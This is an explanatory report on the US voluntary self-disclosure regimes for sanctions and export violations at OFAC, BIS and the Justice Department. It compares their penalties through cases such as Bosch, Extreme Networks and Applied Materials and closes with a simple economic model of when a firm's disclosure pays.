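BIS defines a deliberate decision not to disclose as one in which a firm "uncovers a significant apparent violation that it has committed" and then chooses not to report it. BIS therefore has to learn both that the violation happened and that the firm knew about it. Old emails and audit reports could easily show what the firm knew. But the new factor does not apply to a firm that never looked for violations, because it has uncovered nothing, and this gives firms another reason not to audit.

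Disclosure to BIS is still legally voluntary. Failing to disclose is not a separate violation unless another rule requires the report, but firms that stay silent now risk heavier penalties.

The 2024 rule also added the 2023 policy on tips about other companies to the penalty guidelines. A successful tip now counts toward "exceptional cooperation" if the firm that sent it later faces a case of its own. BIS sets no percentage for this credit. Under the regulations, anyone who learns of a violation "may" notify BIS but does not have to.

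The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) reports that disclosures of significant violations rose by nearly 30 percent in the twelve months after the bureau announced its new policies, compared with the twelve months before. Industry tips that produced usable leads rose by nearly 20 percent. The figures are encouraging but weak evidence that the policies worked. The United States was adding major export controls on Russia and China in the same period, which gave firms more rules to break and more to report. BIS also changed several things at once, so the increase in tips doesn't measure how much firms valued credit in a future case.

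BIS used to let some firms spend part of a suspended or deferred penalty on software or staff for their compliance programs instead of paying it to the government. It ended this because it thought companies should make those investments anyway and "generally should not expect to receive credit" for the cost. A firm's compliance program is still a factor in setting the penalty, but as at OFAC, nobody can say in advance how much it will reduce the penalty.

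### How the Justice Department's offer developed

Until 2016, prosecutors had no written terms for companies that confessed, except in antitrust cases, so companies could only guess from past settlements how they would be treated. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces the present policy to April of that year, when the Justice Department's Criminal Division started a pilot program for foreign bribery.

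Under the pilot, a company that disclosed, cooperated and repaired the problem became eligible for a declination, a decision not to charge it. The company still had to give up its profits from the violation, which is called disgorgement. If it disclosed but did not get a declination, it could get up to 50 percent off its fine, compared with at most 25 percent for a company that had not disclosed. The Criminal Division made the program permanent in 2017. In 2023 it extended the policy to its other corporate cases and raised the maximum reductions to 75 and 50 percent.

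The National Security Division, which prosecutes sanctions and export crimes, issued its own guidance for willful violations, first in October 2016. Until then, according to Shane and Scheetz (2016) in *DOJ Releases Guidance for Business Organizations Regarding Voluntary Self-Disclosures*, disclosure had been a streamlined process of going to the relevant agency. After the guidance, a firm that suspected a crime also had to consider whether to disclose it to prosecutors.

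The division revised its policy in 2019, 2023 and 2024. Each version was more lenient than the last, but none was as lenient as the policies of other parts of the department, according to Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*. The division said it was stricter because these crimes, unlike other corporate wrongdoing, "harm our national security or have the potential to cause such harm".

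Under the 2024 version, a firm that met all the conditions could presume it would get a non-prosecution agreement, and the division could choose to grant a declination instead. The one exception was that a company that bought another business and then reported that business's violations could presume a declination, but the acquired business could not. White Deer received a declination and Unicat received a non-prosecution agreement, which fits this pattern.

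Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* calls the later move from a presumed non-prosecution agreement to a presumed declination materially better for companies. The main benefit is probably avoiding the agreement itself, since the old presumption already spared a qualifying firm a criminal fine. A non-prosecution agreement ties the firm to conditions, often includes an admission, and BIS may hold it against the firm in a later case.

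The Justice Department has weakened its own threat of prosecution. In February 2025 it disbanded the National Security Division's Corporate Enforcement Unit and returned the staff to their earlier posts, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *DOJ Narrows Export Work, Terminates Corporate Enforcement Unit*. It also told the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. That section still handles corporate criminal cases, and it sent Bosch a declination letter in June 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). Still, a promise not to prosecute gives a firm less reason to come forward if it doesn't expect prosecutors to investigate.

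### The department-wide policy of March 2026

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice released one policy for all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust. It replaced the separate policies of the divisions and of the US attorneys' offices, including the National Security Division's. The department now says that it "will decline to prosecute" a company if four conditions hold:

1. The company voluntarily disclosed the misconduct to an appropriate criminal component of the department.
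2. It fully cooperated with the investigation.
3. It repaired the problem in a timely and appropriate way.
4. There are no aggravating circumstances. These can concern the nature and seriousness of the offense, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was in the company, how much harm it did, and whether the company is a repeat offender.

The company must also pay any disgorgement or forfeiture and compensate any victims. Prosecutors may still decline to prosecute if there are aggravating circumstances, after weighing them against the company's disclosure, cooperation and efforts to fix the problem, according to the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*.

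The most detailed definition of full cooperation is in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* of May 2025, on which the department modeled the new policy. A company must hand over all relevant facts that are not legally privileged, identify the source of each fact, and give updates during its own investigation. It must also preserve documents held abroad, translate them on request, and make employees available for interviews where it can. It starts with no cooperation credit and earns it step by step.

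A company that wants a declination for its own crime also has to identify everyone involved in the misconduct. This requirement explicitly covers customers and competitors, so the company may have to report on its own customers. The prospect of a declination is a much stronger reason to name a customer than BIS's credit for tips, but it applies only when the company itself is in trouble.

Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) finds that the new policy leaves the definition of cooperation largely unchanged. Prosecutors must now also consider a company's size, sophistication and finances when judging how well it cooperated, which should help smaller firms. The policy encourages prosecutors to tell a company as soon as practicable whether it qualifies.

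Under the May 2025 text, repair means finding the root cause, disciplining those responsible and their supervisors, keeping proper records and putting an effective compliance program in place. A program built after the crime can meet that last requirement. Under the Criminal Division's 2023 policy, a company with aggravating circumstances could presume a declination only if an effective program already in place at the time of the misconduct had helped find it. The division had dropped that route by May 2025. Prosecutors still consider the earlier program under the department's general principles for charging companies, but the disclosure policy no longer gives it a fixed role. An earlier program is now useful mainly because it helps a firm notice a crime in time to report it promptly.

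The Justice Department has become stricter about repeat offenders. Its Criminal Division used to count an earlier criminal case against a company only if it was from the past five years and involved similar misconduct. Cleary Gottlieb reads the new policy as counting any criminal resolution from the past five years, whatever the misconduct, and any resolution for similar misconduct, however old.

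#### Near misses and everyone else

A firm that cooperated and repaired the problem can still fall short of a declination. It may have reported in good faith but too late, for example, or there may be aggravating circumstances. The department calls such cases near misses and promises the firm:

- a non-prosecution agreement, unless the aggravating circumstances are particularly egregious or there are several of them;
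- a term of less than three years;
- no independent compliance monitor, an outsider who checks on the firm at the firm's expense;
- a reduction of 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the fine range in the US Sentencing Guidelines, which judges use to work out fines for companies.

For all other firms, prosecutors choose the form of the resolution, its length, the compliance obligations and the fine. Cleary Gottlieb puts the largest available reduction in the fine at 50 percent.

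If the Sentencing Guidelines give a range of $20 million to $40 million, a near miss would pay between $5 million and $10 million. A firm that never reported but cooperated fully once caught would pay at least $10 million, so the two could end up with the same fine. This could not happen under the May 2025 policy, which gave every near miss a fixed 75 percent reduction, for a fine of $5 million in this example. The wider range lets prosecutors give larger reductions for better reports, but a firm with an imperfect report can no longer be sure that reporting will lower its fine. It would still get the near-miss promises about the agreement, its length and the monitor.

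### What counts as voluntary

A company can come forward willingly and still fail the Justice Department's test for voluntary self-disclosure. The test has five parts in the May 2025 policy, and the main ones carried over into the 2026 policy.

**The company had no prior duty to disclose the misconduct to the Justice Department.** This wording does not cover a duty to tell another agency, which could matter if the law required cloud providers to report on their customers.

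To qualify, a company must report the misconduct before the department learns of it, with an exception for whistleblowers. If an employee complains both to the company and to the department, the company can still qualify even if the employee reported to the department first. It must report as soon as reasonably practicable and no later than 120 days after the internal complaint.

**Discovery was not imminent.** The company must report before "an imminent threat of disclosure or government investigation", a phrase from the Sentencing Guidelines. A report can fail this test even if the department has not opened a case. If a company comes forward because it expects the story to come out anyway, prosecutors would soon have learned of the conduct without its help.

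**The company must prove that it reported reasonably promptly.** There is no fixed deadline. Andrews and colleagues quote a Justice Department official who said in 2023 that prosecutors had found most disclosures made within about six months to be timely. The department decided that the chemical company Albemarle had waited too long when it reported about nine months after obtaining evidence. The department counts from when the company becomes aware of the misconduct, and encourages firms to report before they finish investigating.

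To qualify, a company disclosing a sanctions or export crime must tell the Justice Department's National Security Division. A company that in good faith tells the wrong part of the department still qualifies. According to Cleary Gottlieb, a good-faith disclosure outside the department qualifies only in specific circumstances, so a firm that suspects a crime takes a risk if it tells only a regulator.

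This creates a problem for a firm that thinks it has made an honest mistake. It might report to BIS or OFAC, keep investigating, and four months later find an email showing that a sales manager knew the deal was illegal. The firm would still get credit from the regulator for coming forward, but it may have lost the chance to get it from prosecutors. Reporting to both the regulator and prosecutors at the start avoids the problem, but it invites prosecutors to look at something that might never have interested them.

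### Is every national security crime "aggravating"?

The Justice Department promises a declination only if there are no aggravating circumstances, which include the "nature and seriousness of the offense". Fagell and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, object that the policy does not explain how prosecutors will judge this. The National Security Division spent a decade arguing that sanctions and export crimes are more serious than other corporate crimes. If it still thinks so, the policy's text allows it to treat nearly all of them as aggravated and rarely grant the promised declination. The text also allows it to compare each case with other export and sanctions cases and treat only the worst as aggravated.

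The division's old policies listed examples of aggravating factors but did not explain how much of a factor was too much. Now that those policies are gone, even the list has no official standing. The division's past cases do not clarify the threshold either. Fagell and colleagues count four public resolutions under its policies in about ten years. Two were declinations for organizations that had been deceived by their employees and had made no unlawful gains. The other two, involving the software company SAP and White Deer, were more ordinary business cases, but the division did not explain how it had weighed the aggravating factors. Firms were waiting to see declinations before they disclosed, but the division could issue them only after a disclosure.

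On March 30, 2026, the Justice Department's National Security Division confirmed that the new department-wide corporate enforcement policy applied to its cases and told companies where to send disclosures. In June, it declined to prosecute Bosch over more than $70 million in sales to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Mayer Brown's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement* (2026) reports that the decision rested partly on the absence of aggravating circumstances. John Eisenberg, the head of the division, said the decision showed "the clear benefits for companies that promptly disclose".

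If four years of sales to a listed Chinese company were not aggravated, a crime does not count as aggravated merely because it concerns national security. But one case does not define the term. Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026) warns that the scale and duration of the conduct remain central. A firm whose executives were involved, or whose goods reached a weapons program, still has little guidance.

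### The three offers compared

| | OFAC | BIS | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm risks | Civil fine | Civil fine and loss of export rights | Criminal charges |
| Reward for a qualifying disclosure | Base penalty falls by half or more | Highest possible base penalty falls by half | No prosecution, if the firm also cooperates and repairs the problem and there are no aggravating circumstances |
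| What the firm still pays | The reduced fine | The reduced fine | Its profits from the violation, and compensation to any victims |
| If it cooperates without a qualifying disclosure | Usually 25 to 40 percent off the base penalty | A possible reduction of no set size | 50 to 75 percent off the fine for a near miss, otherwise 50 percent at most |
| When it is too late to disclose | A federal, state or local agency has already discovered the violation | A US agency has learned of it and opened an inquiry | The department already knows, or discovery is imminent |
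| Whom it must tell | OFAC, or another agency if OFAC agrees | BIS's Office of Export Enforcement | Prosecutors, with limited exceptions |
| Cost of deliberate silence | The firm gives up the discount | It gives up the discount, and BIS may raise the penalty | It gives up the promise of a declination |
| Weight of a compliance program | At OFAC's discretion | At BIS's discretion, with no credit for what it cost | The firm must have an effective one by the time of the resolution |

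To see how the offers combine, suppose the ten $150,000 sales in the earlier example broke both sanctions and export rules and earned the company $300,000 in profit. If the company discloses everything and neither civil agency finds the case egregious, it faces a base penalty of $750,000 at OFAC and up to $750,000 at BIS. The Justice Department would decline to prosecute if the company gave up the $300,000. The agencies may credit payments made to one another, as they did with Unicat, so the total could be well below the sum of the three. Without disclosure, the base penalty would be $2 million at OFAC and up to $1.5 million at BIS.

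Even with a declination, the civil fines can be much larger than what the company gives up to prosecutors. They could also be higher than in this example, because a company needs a declination only if someone acted willfully, and willfulness is one of the main things that make a civil case egregious. If the case were egregious, the base penalty after disclosure would be $1,888,500 at OFAC and, using the 2024 maximum, up to $1,824,960 at BIS.

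A company deciding whether to disclose also has to consider factors that no agency lists in a table. Andrews and colleagues mention the expense of an investigation of unpredictable length, and the publicity when the department announces the result, which it does even when it declines to prosecute. They also point out that a firm that waits, gets caught and then cooperates can still receive credit. The more credit it can receive, the less it risks by staying silent.

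## What happened to firms that disclosed and firms that did not

Few companies have publicly tested the Justice Department's offer in sanctions and export cases, but two did so in 2026 with different results. Bosch and Extreme Networks both went to prosecutors before finishing their internal investigations. Prosecutors declined to charge Bosch in June. In October, they gave Extreme a non-prosecution agreement, which the department's new policy promises to companies that narrowly fail to qualify for a declination.

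### Bosch

Between September 2020 and September 2024, two Bosch subsidiaries outside the United States sold Huawei more than $70 million of sensors and software without a US license. They needed one because the foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology, if the buyer is Huawei or one of certain other companies on the Entity List. A salesperson might easily have assumed that US law didn't cover foreign-made products. In its letter declining to prosecute, the Department of Justice (2026) found that Bosch had missed several warnings from other companies that the rule might apply.

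Bosch reported itself to prosecutors and BIS while its internal investigation of the problem was still going on. The letter gives four reasons for not prosecuting. The first three are that Bosch disclosed in good time, cooperated, and fixed the problem, partly by adding 66 people to its trade compliance staff. The fourth is that BIS was already going to fine it about $36 million. This last reason comes from the general principles for charging companies, under which prosecutors consider whether a civil penalty is enough, and is not one of the conditions in the department's disclosure policy.

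Bosch had to give up its pre-tax profits from the sales, but the department let it count part of what it paid BIS. The exact BIS fine is in the Justice Department's announcement:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| BIS fine | $36,184,680 |
| Profits to give up | $11,430,098 |
| Credit for money paid to BIS | −$7,829,069 |
| Total | $39,785,709 |

The total is just under 57 percent of $70 million and about three and a half times the profit. The BIS civil fine makes up nine-tenths of it, and the declination added only $3.6 million. If the sales were $72.4 million, which is consistent with "over $70 million", the BIS fine was exactly half their value, the highest base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious case.

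How much the declination helped Bosch is less clear. A crime would require willful violations, and Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not willful. Prosecutors never settled the question because they decided not to investigate further. A declination helps a company most when it would otherwise face charges, and Bosch may not have faced any. The letter also leaves prosecutors free to charge individuals and to reopen the case if new information changes their view.

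### Extreme Networks

Extreme's trouble began in March 2018, when its Russian subsidiary took over another company's customers. One of them was the missile plant, Avangard in Moscow, which was off limits because a state company on OFAC's list owned most of it. According to Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685* (2026), Extreme's compliance team reviewed the purchase, including a contract that named the plant, and did not recognize the problem.

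The Russian subsidiary then kept selling to the plant under another company's name. It entered that name in Extreme's customer database and told the plant's staff to use it when they registered on Extreme's website. The compliance team screened all nine later orders because Extreme reviewed every deal involving Russia. Seven of the nine listed the plant's email addresses or its Moscow office. Twice in late 2020, Extreme asked its distributor for the buyer's website, and both times the distributor sent the plant's. When Extreme asked about the apparent military ties, the distributor said it had made a mistake and sent a different website, and Extreme approved the orders.

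A whistleblower inside the company reported some of this in April 2022, according to Morrison Foerster. Extreme investigated with outside lawyers. Several months later it received more allegations and reopened the investigation. It was still investigating in October when a journalist called with information suggesting that the Russian employees had acted deliberately. Extreme went to prosecutors a few days before the article appeared.

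Four years later, prosecutors decided that Extreme had come forward too late for a declination, because it already expected press coverage soon. They gave it credit for its earlier attempts to find out what had happened, its cooperation and its corrective measures, which included closing the Russian subsidiary. Extreme agreed to pay a $487,861 fine and forfeit the same amount. The agreement requires no outside monitor and lasts three years, although the policy says that near misses should get less than three.

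OFAC settled on the same day and took a different view of the disclosure. It found the case egregious but accepted the report as a voluntary self-disclosure, which halved the base penalty from $3,399,300 to $1,699,650. It then took off another 10 percent, leaving $1,529,685, and credited the criminal fine against that sum, so Extreme owed OFAC $1,041,824. In total, Extreme paid about $2.02 million, more than four times its revenue from the sales, which was less than $500,000.

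Missing the declination probably cost Extreme little money. With a declination, it would still have had to give up its profits, and it would have owed OFAC the full $1,529,685, with no criminal fine to credit against that penalty. Assuming OFAC would have set the same penalty and given no other credit, Extreme lost only the difference between the revenue it forfeited and the profit it would have given up. It also has to report and certify to prosecutors for three years, and it has an agreement on its record that BIS can consider in a later case. OFAC's decision to accept the disclosure saved Extreme far more money, reducing the base penalty by about $1.7 million.

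### What the two cases show about timing

Extreme disclosed about six months after the whistleblower's report. Prosecutors usually accept a delay of that length, so it might not have disqualified Extreme by itself, but the journalist's involvement did. A company that waits to finish its investigation risks someone else talking first. Bosch disclosed before its investigation ended, and no reporter seems to have been involved.

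The two cases are limited evidence of how much prompt disclosure matters. The Bosch letter does not say when the company found or reported the problem, so we cannot compare how fast the two companies moved. The conduct was also very different, since Bosch misread a complicated rule about sensors, while Extreme's employees allegedly hid that they were supplying a missile plant. Prosecutors cited the timing as their reason, but nobody knows whether they would have declined the Extreme case if the company had called them in May 2022.

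Extreme also had very little to lose by disclosing when it did, because the article was about to come out and OFAC and the Justice Department could have read it. OFAC still cut the base penalty in half, although the discount is meant for information it would not otherwise receive, and Extreme disclosed only a few days before the article. Extreme helped considerably afterward, but OFAC has a separate discount for cooperation.

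Neither case shows that the March 2026 policy encourages companies to disclose. Extreme disclosed in October 2022, more than three years before the policy, under stricter terms. Bosch almost certainly disclosed under those earlier terms too, since its sales ended in September 2024 and the declination came only three months after the policy.

### The earlier cases

The National Security Division has reached four public resolutions under its own policy. One was a non-prosecution agreement with SAP in 2021. In two others, the Division declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma and Universities Space Research Association, whose employees had deceived them.

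In May 2024, the Justice Department declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, a biochemicals company. Kini, O'Neil and colleagues, in *DOJ National Security Division Issues First-Ever Declination Under Enforcement Policy*, use the case to warn about outsiders who pose as members of real institutions to get around export laws. Fagell and colleagues consider the national security stakes in both cases fairly low.

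Universities Space Research Association, a nonprofit, distributed flight control software for NASA. Jonathan Soong, the employee responsible for checking buyers against the Entity List, knowingly sold the software to a listed Beijing university through an intermediary. He also had some buyers pay into his own account. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of Company That Self-Disclosed Export Control Offenses*, the scheme was exposed after NASA asked about sales to buyers in China. Soong at first lied and fabricated records of his checks. When the association's lawyers confronted him with contrary evidence, he admitted he had known the university was listed.

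The association told prosecutors within days, before it knew how far the problem went. In April 2025, prosecutors declined to charge the association. Soong received a 20-month prison sentence. The association repaid the government for the money he had embezzled and the working hours he had spent on the embezzlement.

Prosecutors treated the association's disclosure as voluntary even though the investigation began with a question from NASA, while Extreme lost its declination because of a question from a journalist. The association was in a better position because NASA, as far as the public account shows, had not found a crime when it asked about the sales, and because the association reported as soon as Soong confessed. Extreme, by contrast, had been dealing with allegations for months.

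The fourth resolution covered White Deer and Unicat. Unicat's new chief executive, appointed by White Deer, found the pending Iranian deal in June 2021 and canceled it immediately. Outside lawyers investigated for about a month, and White Deer and Unicat's new managers made their disclosure before the investigation was complete. The Justice Department accepted the disclosure as timely, taking into account that the pandemic had delayed the new chief executive's first visit.

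Unicat disclosed everything through its new owner, White Deer, and still paid more than it had taken in from the unlawful sales. OFAC found the case egregious. Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, reports that employees had taken some payments in cash and were told to obscure references to Iran. The statutory maximum penalty was $8,035,626, which disclosure halved to about $4.02 million. OFAC settled for $3,882,797, only about 3 percent less. Because the agencies credited one another's penalties, this was also the total Unicat paid for the sanctions and export violations, about 117 percent of its $3.33 million in revenue from the sales. White Deer avoided prosecution, but it owned the company that had to pay, and it sought reimbursement from the people who had sold it Unicat.

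### BIS penalties with and without a disclosure

BIS has handled similar violations very differently. Bosch, GlobalFoundries, Exyte and Applied Materials each supplied Chinese companies on the Entity List without the necessary license, or caused others to do so. Of the four, only Applied Materials did not disclose its violations.

In November 2024, the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries agreed to pay $500,000 for shipping about 5,697 silicon wafers worth $17.1 million to SJ Semiconductor, a company on the Entity List. The penalty was 2.9 percent of the value of the goods. Under rules the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had adopted two months earlier, the base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious case could have been as high as $8.55 million. The entry in the BIS *Annual Report to Congress* gives no reason for the low penalty.

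Exyte, a German engineering company, fared much worse in January 2026. Its Shanghai affiliate admitted causing the transfer of about $2.8 million of goods to SMIC, according to Crowell & Moring's *Export Control Compliance*. The goods were in the broad category that export rules treat as least sensitive, and distributors with no ties to Exyte had moved them within China. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026) emphasizes that BIS fined Exyte $1.5 million despite its voluntary disclosures and cooperation. The fine is slightly more than half the value of the goods, so disclosure and cooperation did not bring it below the highest base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious case.

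Applied Materials paid the statutory maximum of $252,500,300 in February 2026. Much of BIS's detailed account of what went wrong concerns a mistaken reading of the law. The company's trade compliance group believed that equipment became foreign-made if workers in Korea "substantially transformed" it. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. The company's computer system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block by hand whenever a shipment passed their checklist for the customs test.

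Applied Materials expected to lose between $112 million and $150 million a year if it stopped selling these machines to SMIC, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. It had applied for licenses to ship from Massachusetts and was still waiting for answers. In January 2021 a manager warned that competitors were telling SMIC they "can deliver now". Senior executives at both companies were committed to the Korean plan.

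The order's account of the case does not mention a self-disclosure, and a fine at the statutory maximum would be hard to reconcile with one. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban, but suspended it on the condition that the company pays the fine and completes two audits. If the audits find possible violations, the company "may voluntarily disclose" them, but it must hand over the related export records whether or not it does, which leaves little to disclose voluntarily.

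BIS charged Applied Materials twice the value of its goods and Bosch about half. It is tempting to credit disclosure with that fourfold difference, but the penalty rules suggest that disclosure accounts for only part of it. Where twice the value of the goods sets the statutory maximum, the highest base penalties are:

| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious | Half the value | The full value |
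| Egregious | The full value | Twice the value |

Bosch's fine fits a disclosed, non-egregious violation, while Applied Materials' fits an undisclosed, egregious one. Each of those two differences doubles the base penalty. If Applied Materials had disclosed and BIS had still found the case egregious, the base penalty could have been about $126 million, half as much as without disclosure but still twice the rate Bosch paid.

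Applied Materials also avoided prosecution; it says the Justice Department closed its review. Both companies had misread the rules on foreign-made goods, and neither was criminally charged, although Bosch had disclosed and Applied Materials apparently had not. Bosch also had to give up its profits to avoid charges. Prosecutors may have had good reasons to treat the cases this way, but a compliance officer reading about both would see little reward for going to the Justice Department.

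### What OFAC's cases add

OFAC states in each settlement whether the firm disclosed and whether the case was egregious, which makes its cases easier to sort. In March 2026 it settled with TradeStation, an online brokerage, for $1,110,661 over 481 apparent violations involving customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea. All were disclosed and non-egregious. That October, Bank of America paid more than ten times as much to settle 475 non-egregious apparent violations, most of them undisclosed. OFAC applies a much harsher penalty schedule to undisclosed violations, but some of the gap may reflect larger underlying transactions.

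AEL agreed to pay $275 million in a case it had not disclosed to OFAC. It bought liquefied petroleum gas from a trader in Dubai who claimed that the gas came from Oman and Iraq, but OFAC found warning signs that it was really Iranian. The purchases caused US banks to process 32 payments worth about $192 million. The likely maximum penalty was twice that value, about $384 million, so the settlement was roughly 28 percent below it. OFAC said it had taken AEL's corrective steps and cooperation into account. Disclosure would have halved the base penalty to about $192 million before any reduction for those factors.

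Here is what the firms in these cases paid, compared with the value of the transactions:

| Firm | Disclosed? | Value or revenue | Paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Yes | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 2.9% |
| Exyte | Yes | About $2.8 million | $1.5 million | About 54% |
| Bosch | Yes | Over $70 million | $39.8 million | Just under 57% |
| Unicat | Yes | $3.3 million | $3.9 million | 117% |
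| AEL | No | $192.1 million | $275 million | 143% |
| Applied Materials | Apparently not | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Extreme Networks | Yes, but too late for prosecutors | Under $0.5 million | $2.0 million | Over 400% |

The firms that disclosed mostly paid a smaller share. Extreme is the exception because OFAC's maximum penalty is at least $377,700 per violation, however small the transaction. Extreme's nine sales averaged a little over $50,000, so even half the maximum was several times what the company earned from them. The same can happen at BIS, where Haas Automation, a machine tool maker, agreed to pay $1.5 million over parts worth $29,254. For small transactions, the number of violations and the egregiousness finding can matter far more than the value of the goods.

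### Rising penalties

Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from $16 million in calendar year 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to the bureau's annual report. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told a House subcommittee that it was "stepping up enforcement actions in all areas".

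The increase comes from very few cases. Ten companies account for all of the $108 million in civil penalties that the report lists for fiscal year 2025, apart from a small antiboycott case. Cadence Design Systems, which sold chip design tools to a Chinese military university, accounts for $95.3 million of that. The other nine companies together paid less than $13 million. In 2026, the fine on Applied Materials was more than twice the civil total for 2025. Only Seagate, another company that had not disclosed, has paid a larger fine.

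Lawyers advising clients on the trend therefore have few cases to work from. Torres Trade Law's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) draws its lessons from three, those of Exyte, Applied Materials and Teledyne, the owner of the thermal camera maker FLIR.

Companies that disclose also seem to be paying more. GlobalFoundries paid 2.9 percent of the value of its goods in late 2024. In July 2025, Andritz paid exactly half the value of machine parts sent to Russia, which matches the highest base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious case. Exyte and Bosch each paid BIS about half in 2026. The three later cases suggest that BIS now treats half the value as the normal penalty for companies that disclose. But there are only a handful of cases, and GlobalFoundries may have had mitigating circumstances that the others lacked.

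CSIS mentions pending legislation that could raise fines further. As with BIS's 2024 rules, the increase would apply to firms that disclose violations as well as to those that get caught.

### The cases that nobody publishes

Most disclosures never lead to a published settlement. When BIS responds with a warning letter or no action, the outcome may never become public. In fiscal year 2025 the bureau issued 455 warning letters, more than 45 for every company it fined. Its annual report doesn't include how many of those letters went to firms that had disclosed, or how many disclosures the bureau received. The total can't be worked out from the nearly 30 percent rise in disclosures that BIS reported after its 2023 policy change. OFAC's figure of about 125 disclosers a year was a forecast from 2009.

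The share of disclosures that end without a penalty would be the most useful figure for a company deciding whether to disclose, but it is missing. The 455 letters suggest that the share may be high, especially for minor violations. If so, the published cases overstate the penalties that disclosers usually face, because they include only violations serious enough to be fined.

The record also leaves out firms that stayed silent and were never caught, which makes silence look more expensive than it is. Suppose 100 exporters each make the same unlawful $1 million sale. Fifty disclose, and BIS fines ten of them $500,000 each and warns the rest. The other fifty stay silent, and BIS catches two and fines them $1 million each. Anyone reading the settlements would conclude that disclosure cuts the cost in half, but the average discloser paid $100,000 and the average silent exporter paid $40,000.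 If BIS had caught ten silent firms instead of two, their average would have been $200,000, and disclosure would have cut the cost in half. Individual fines are the same size in both cases, so readers can't tell from the size of published fines which case is closer to the truth.

Even if every violation were public, the two groups would be hard to compare, because the firms that disclose differ from those that don't. White Deer reported a scheme it had inherited from the previous owners. Universities Space Research Association reported an employee who had been stealing from it. Extreme's managers in the United States reported people in Russia who had allegedly deceived them, and Bosch reported a legal error by staff who had misunderstood a rule. In each case, the people who decided to disclose had little reason to fear prison. Unicat's former chief executive ran his scheme for about seven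 years without reporting it, and it came out only after someone else had replaced him.

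## Economic models of when a firm reports itself

A firm can't tell from published settlements whether disclosure pays. Economists have instead modeled what a firm would do if it cared only about its expected costs. Real firms are more complicated, but the models show which facts the answer depends on.

### The disclosure inequality

Suppose a firm has found a violation that the government does not know about. Its choice depends on:

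- *r*, the penalty it pays if it discloses;
- *s*, the penalty it pays if it stays silent and the government finds out;
- *p*, the chance that the government finds out.

Disclosure costs *r* for certain. Silence costs *s* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages out to *p* × *s*. So the firm discloses if

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

or, dividing both sides by *s*, if *p* is at least *r*/*s*. That ratio is the break-even chance of detection. If disclosure halves the penalty, it pays only when the firm thinks it has at least an even chance of getting caught.

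In the earlier example of ten $150,000 sales to a sanctioned buyer, OFAC's base penalty in a non-egregious case is $750,000 with disclosure and $2 million without, so the break-even chance of detection is 37.5 percent. In an egregious case it is 50 percent. For a single non-egregious $1,000 transaction it is 5 percent, so firms have the strongest incentive to disclose some of the least important violations.

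These figures assume that every disclosure ends in a fine, but many probably end in a warning letter, so *r* should be an average over all outcomes. In the earlier example of 100 exporters, the average discloser paid $100,000 and a silent firm that got caught paid $1 million, so the break-even chance of getting caught was 10 percent. Silence therefore cost less than disclosure on average when BIS caught 4 percent of the silent firms, and more when it caught 20 percent.

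A firm decides whether to report a violation based on its own estimate of *p* for that violation at the time. Extreme Networks' estimate must have jumped when the journalist called. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, studied violators with different chances of getting caught and found that even under the best enforcement regime, only those with a high enough chance report themselves.

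### Costs beyond the penalty

A firm that discloses also has to pay for an investigation, and it may face bad publicity and lawsuits from shareholders or business partners. Call these extra costs *a*, and assume for simplicity that they are the same whether the firm comes forward or gets caught. There is also a chance, *d*, that the agency denies credit and charges the full penalty. The firm then discloses if

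(1 − *d*) × *r* + *d* × *s* + *a* ≤ *p* × (*s* + *a*)

The table adds these complications one at a time to the non-egregious version of the ten sales. The $500,000 in extra costs and the 10 percent chance of denial are invented, but the penalties and the 40 percent cooperation discount come from OFAC's guidelines.

| What the firm considers | Expected cost of disclosing | Cost of getting caught | Break-even chance |
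|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | $750,000 | $2,000,000 | 37.5% |
| Also $500,000 of extra costs | $1,250,000 | $2,500,000 | 50% |
| Also a 10% chance of denial | $1,375,000 | $2,500,000 | 55% |
| Also 40% off for cooperating without credit | $1,295,000 | $1,700,000 | 76% |

The extra costs discourage disclosure because a firm that discloses is certain to pay them, while a firm that stays silent pays them only if it is caught. The cooperation discount has the largest effect in the table because it makes staying silent less risky.

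Harsher consequences for getting caught have the opposite effect. If a conviction or the loss of export rights raised the penalty for a silent firm to $10 million, and disclosure reliably avoided it, the break-even chance in the second row would fall to about 12 percent. BIS's threat to penalize deliberate silence also lowers the break-even chance.

### Why the government might offer a discount at all

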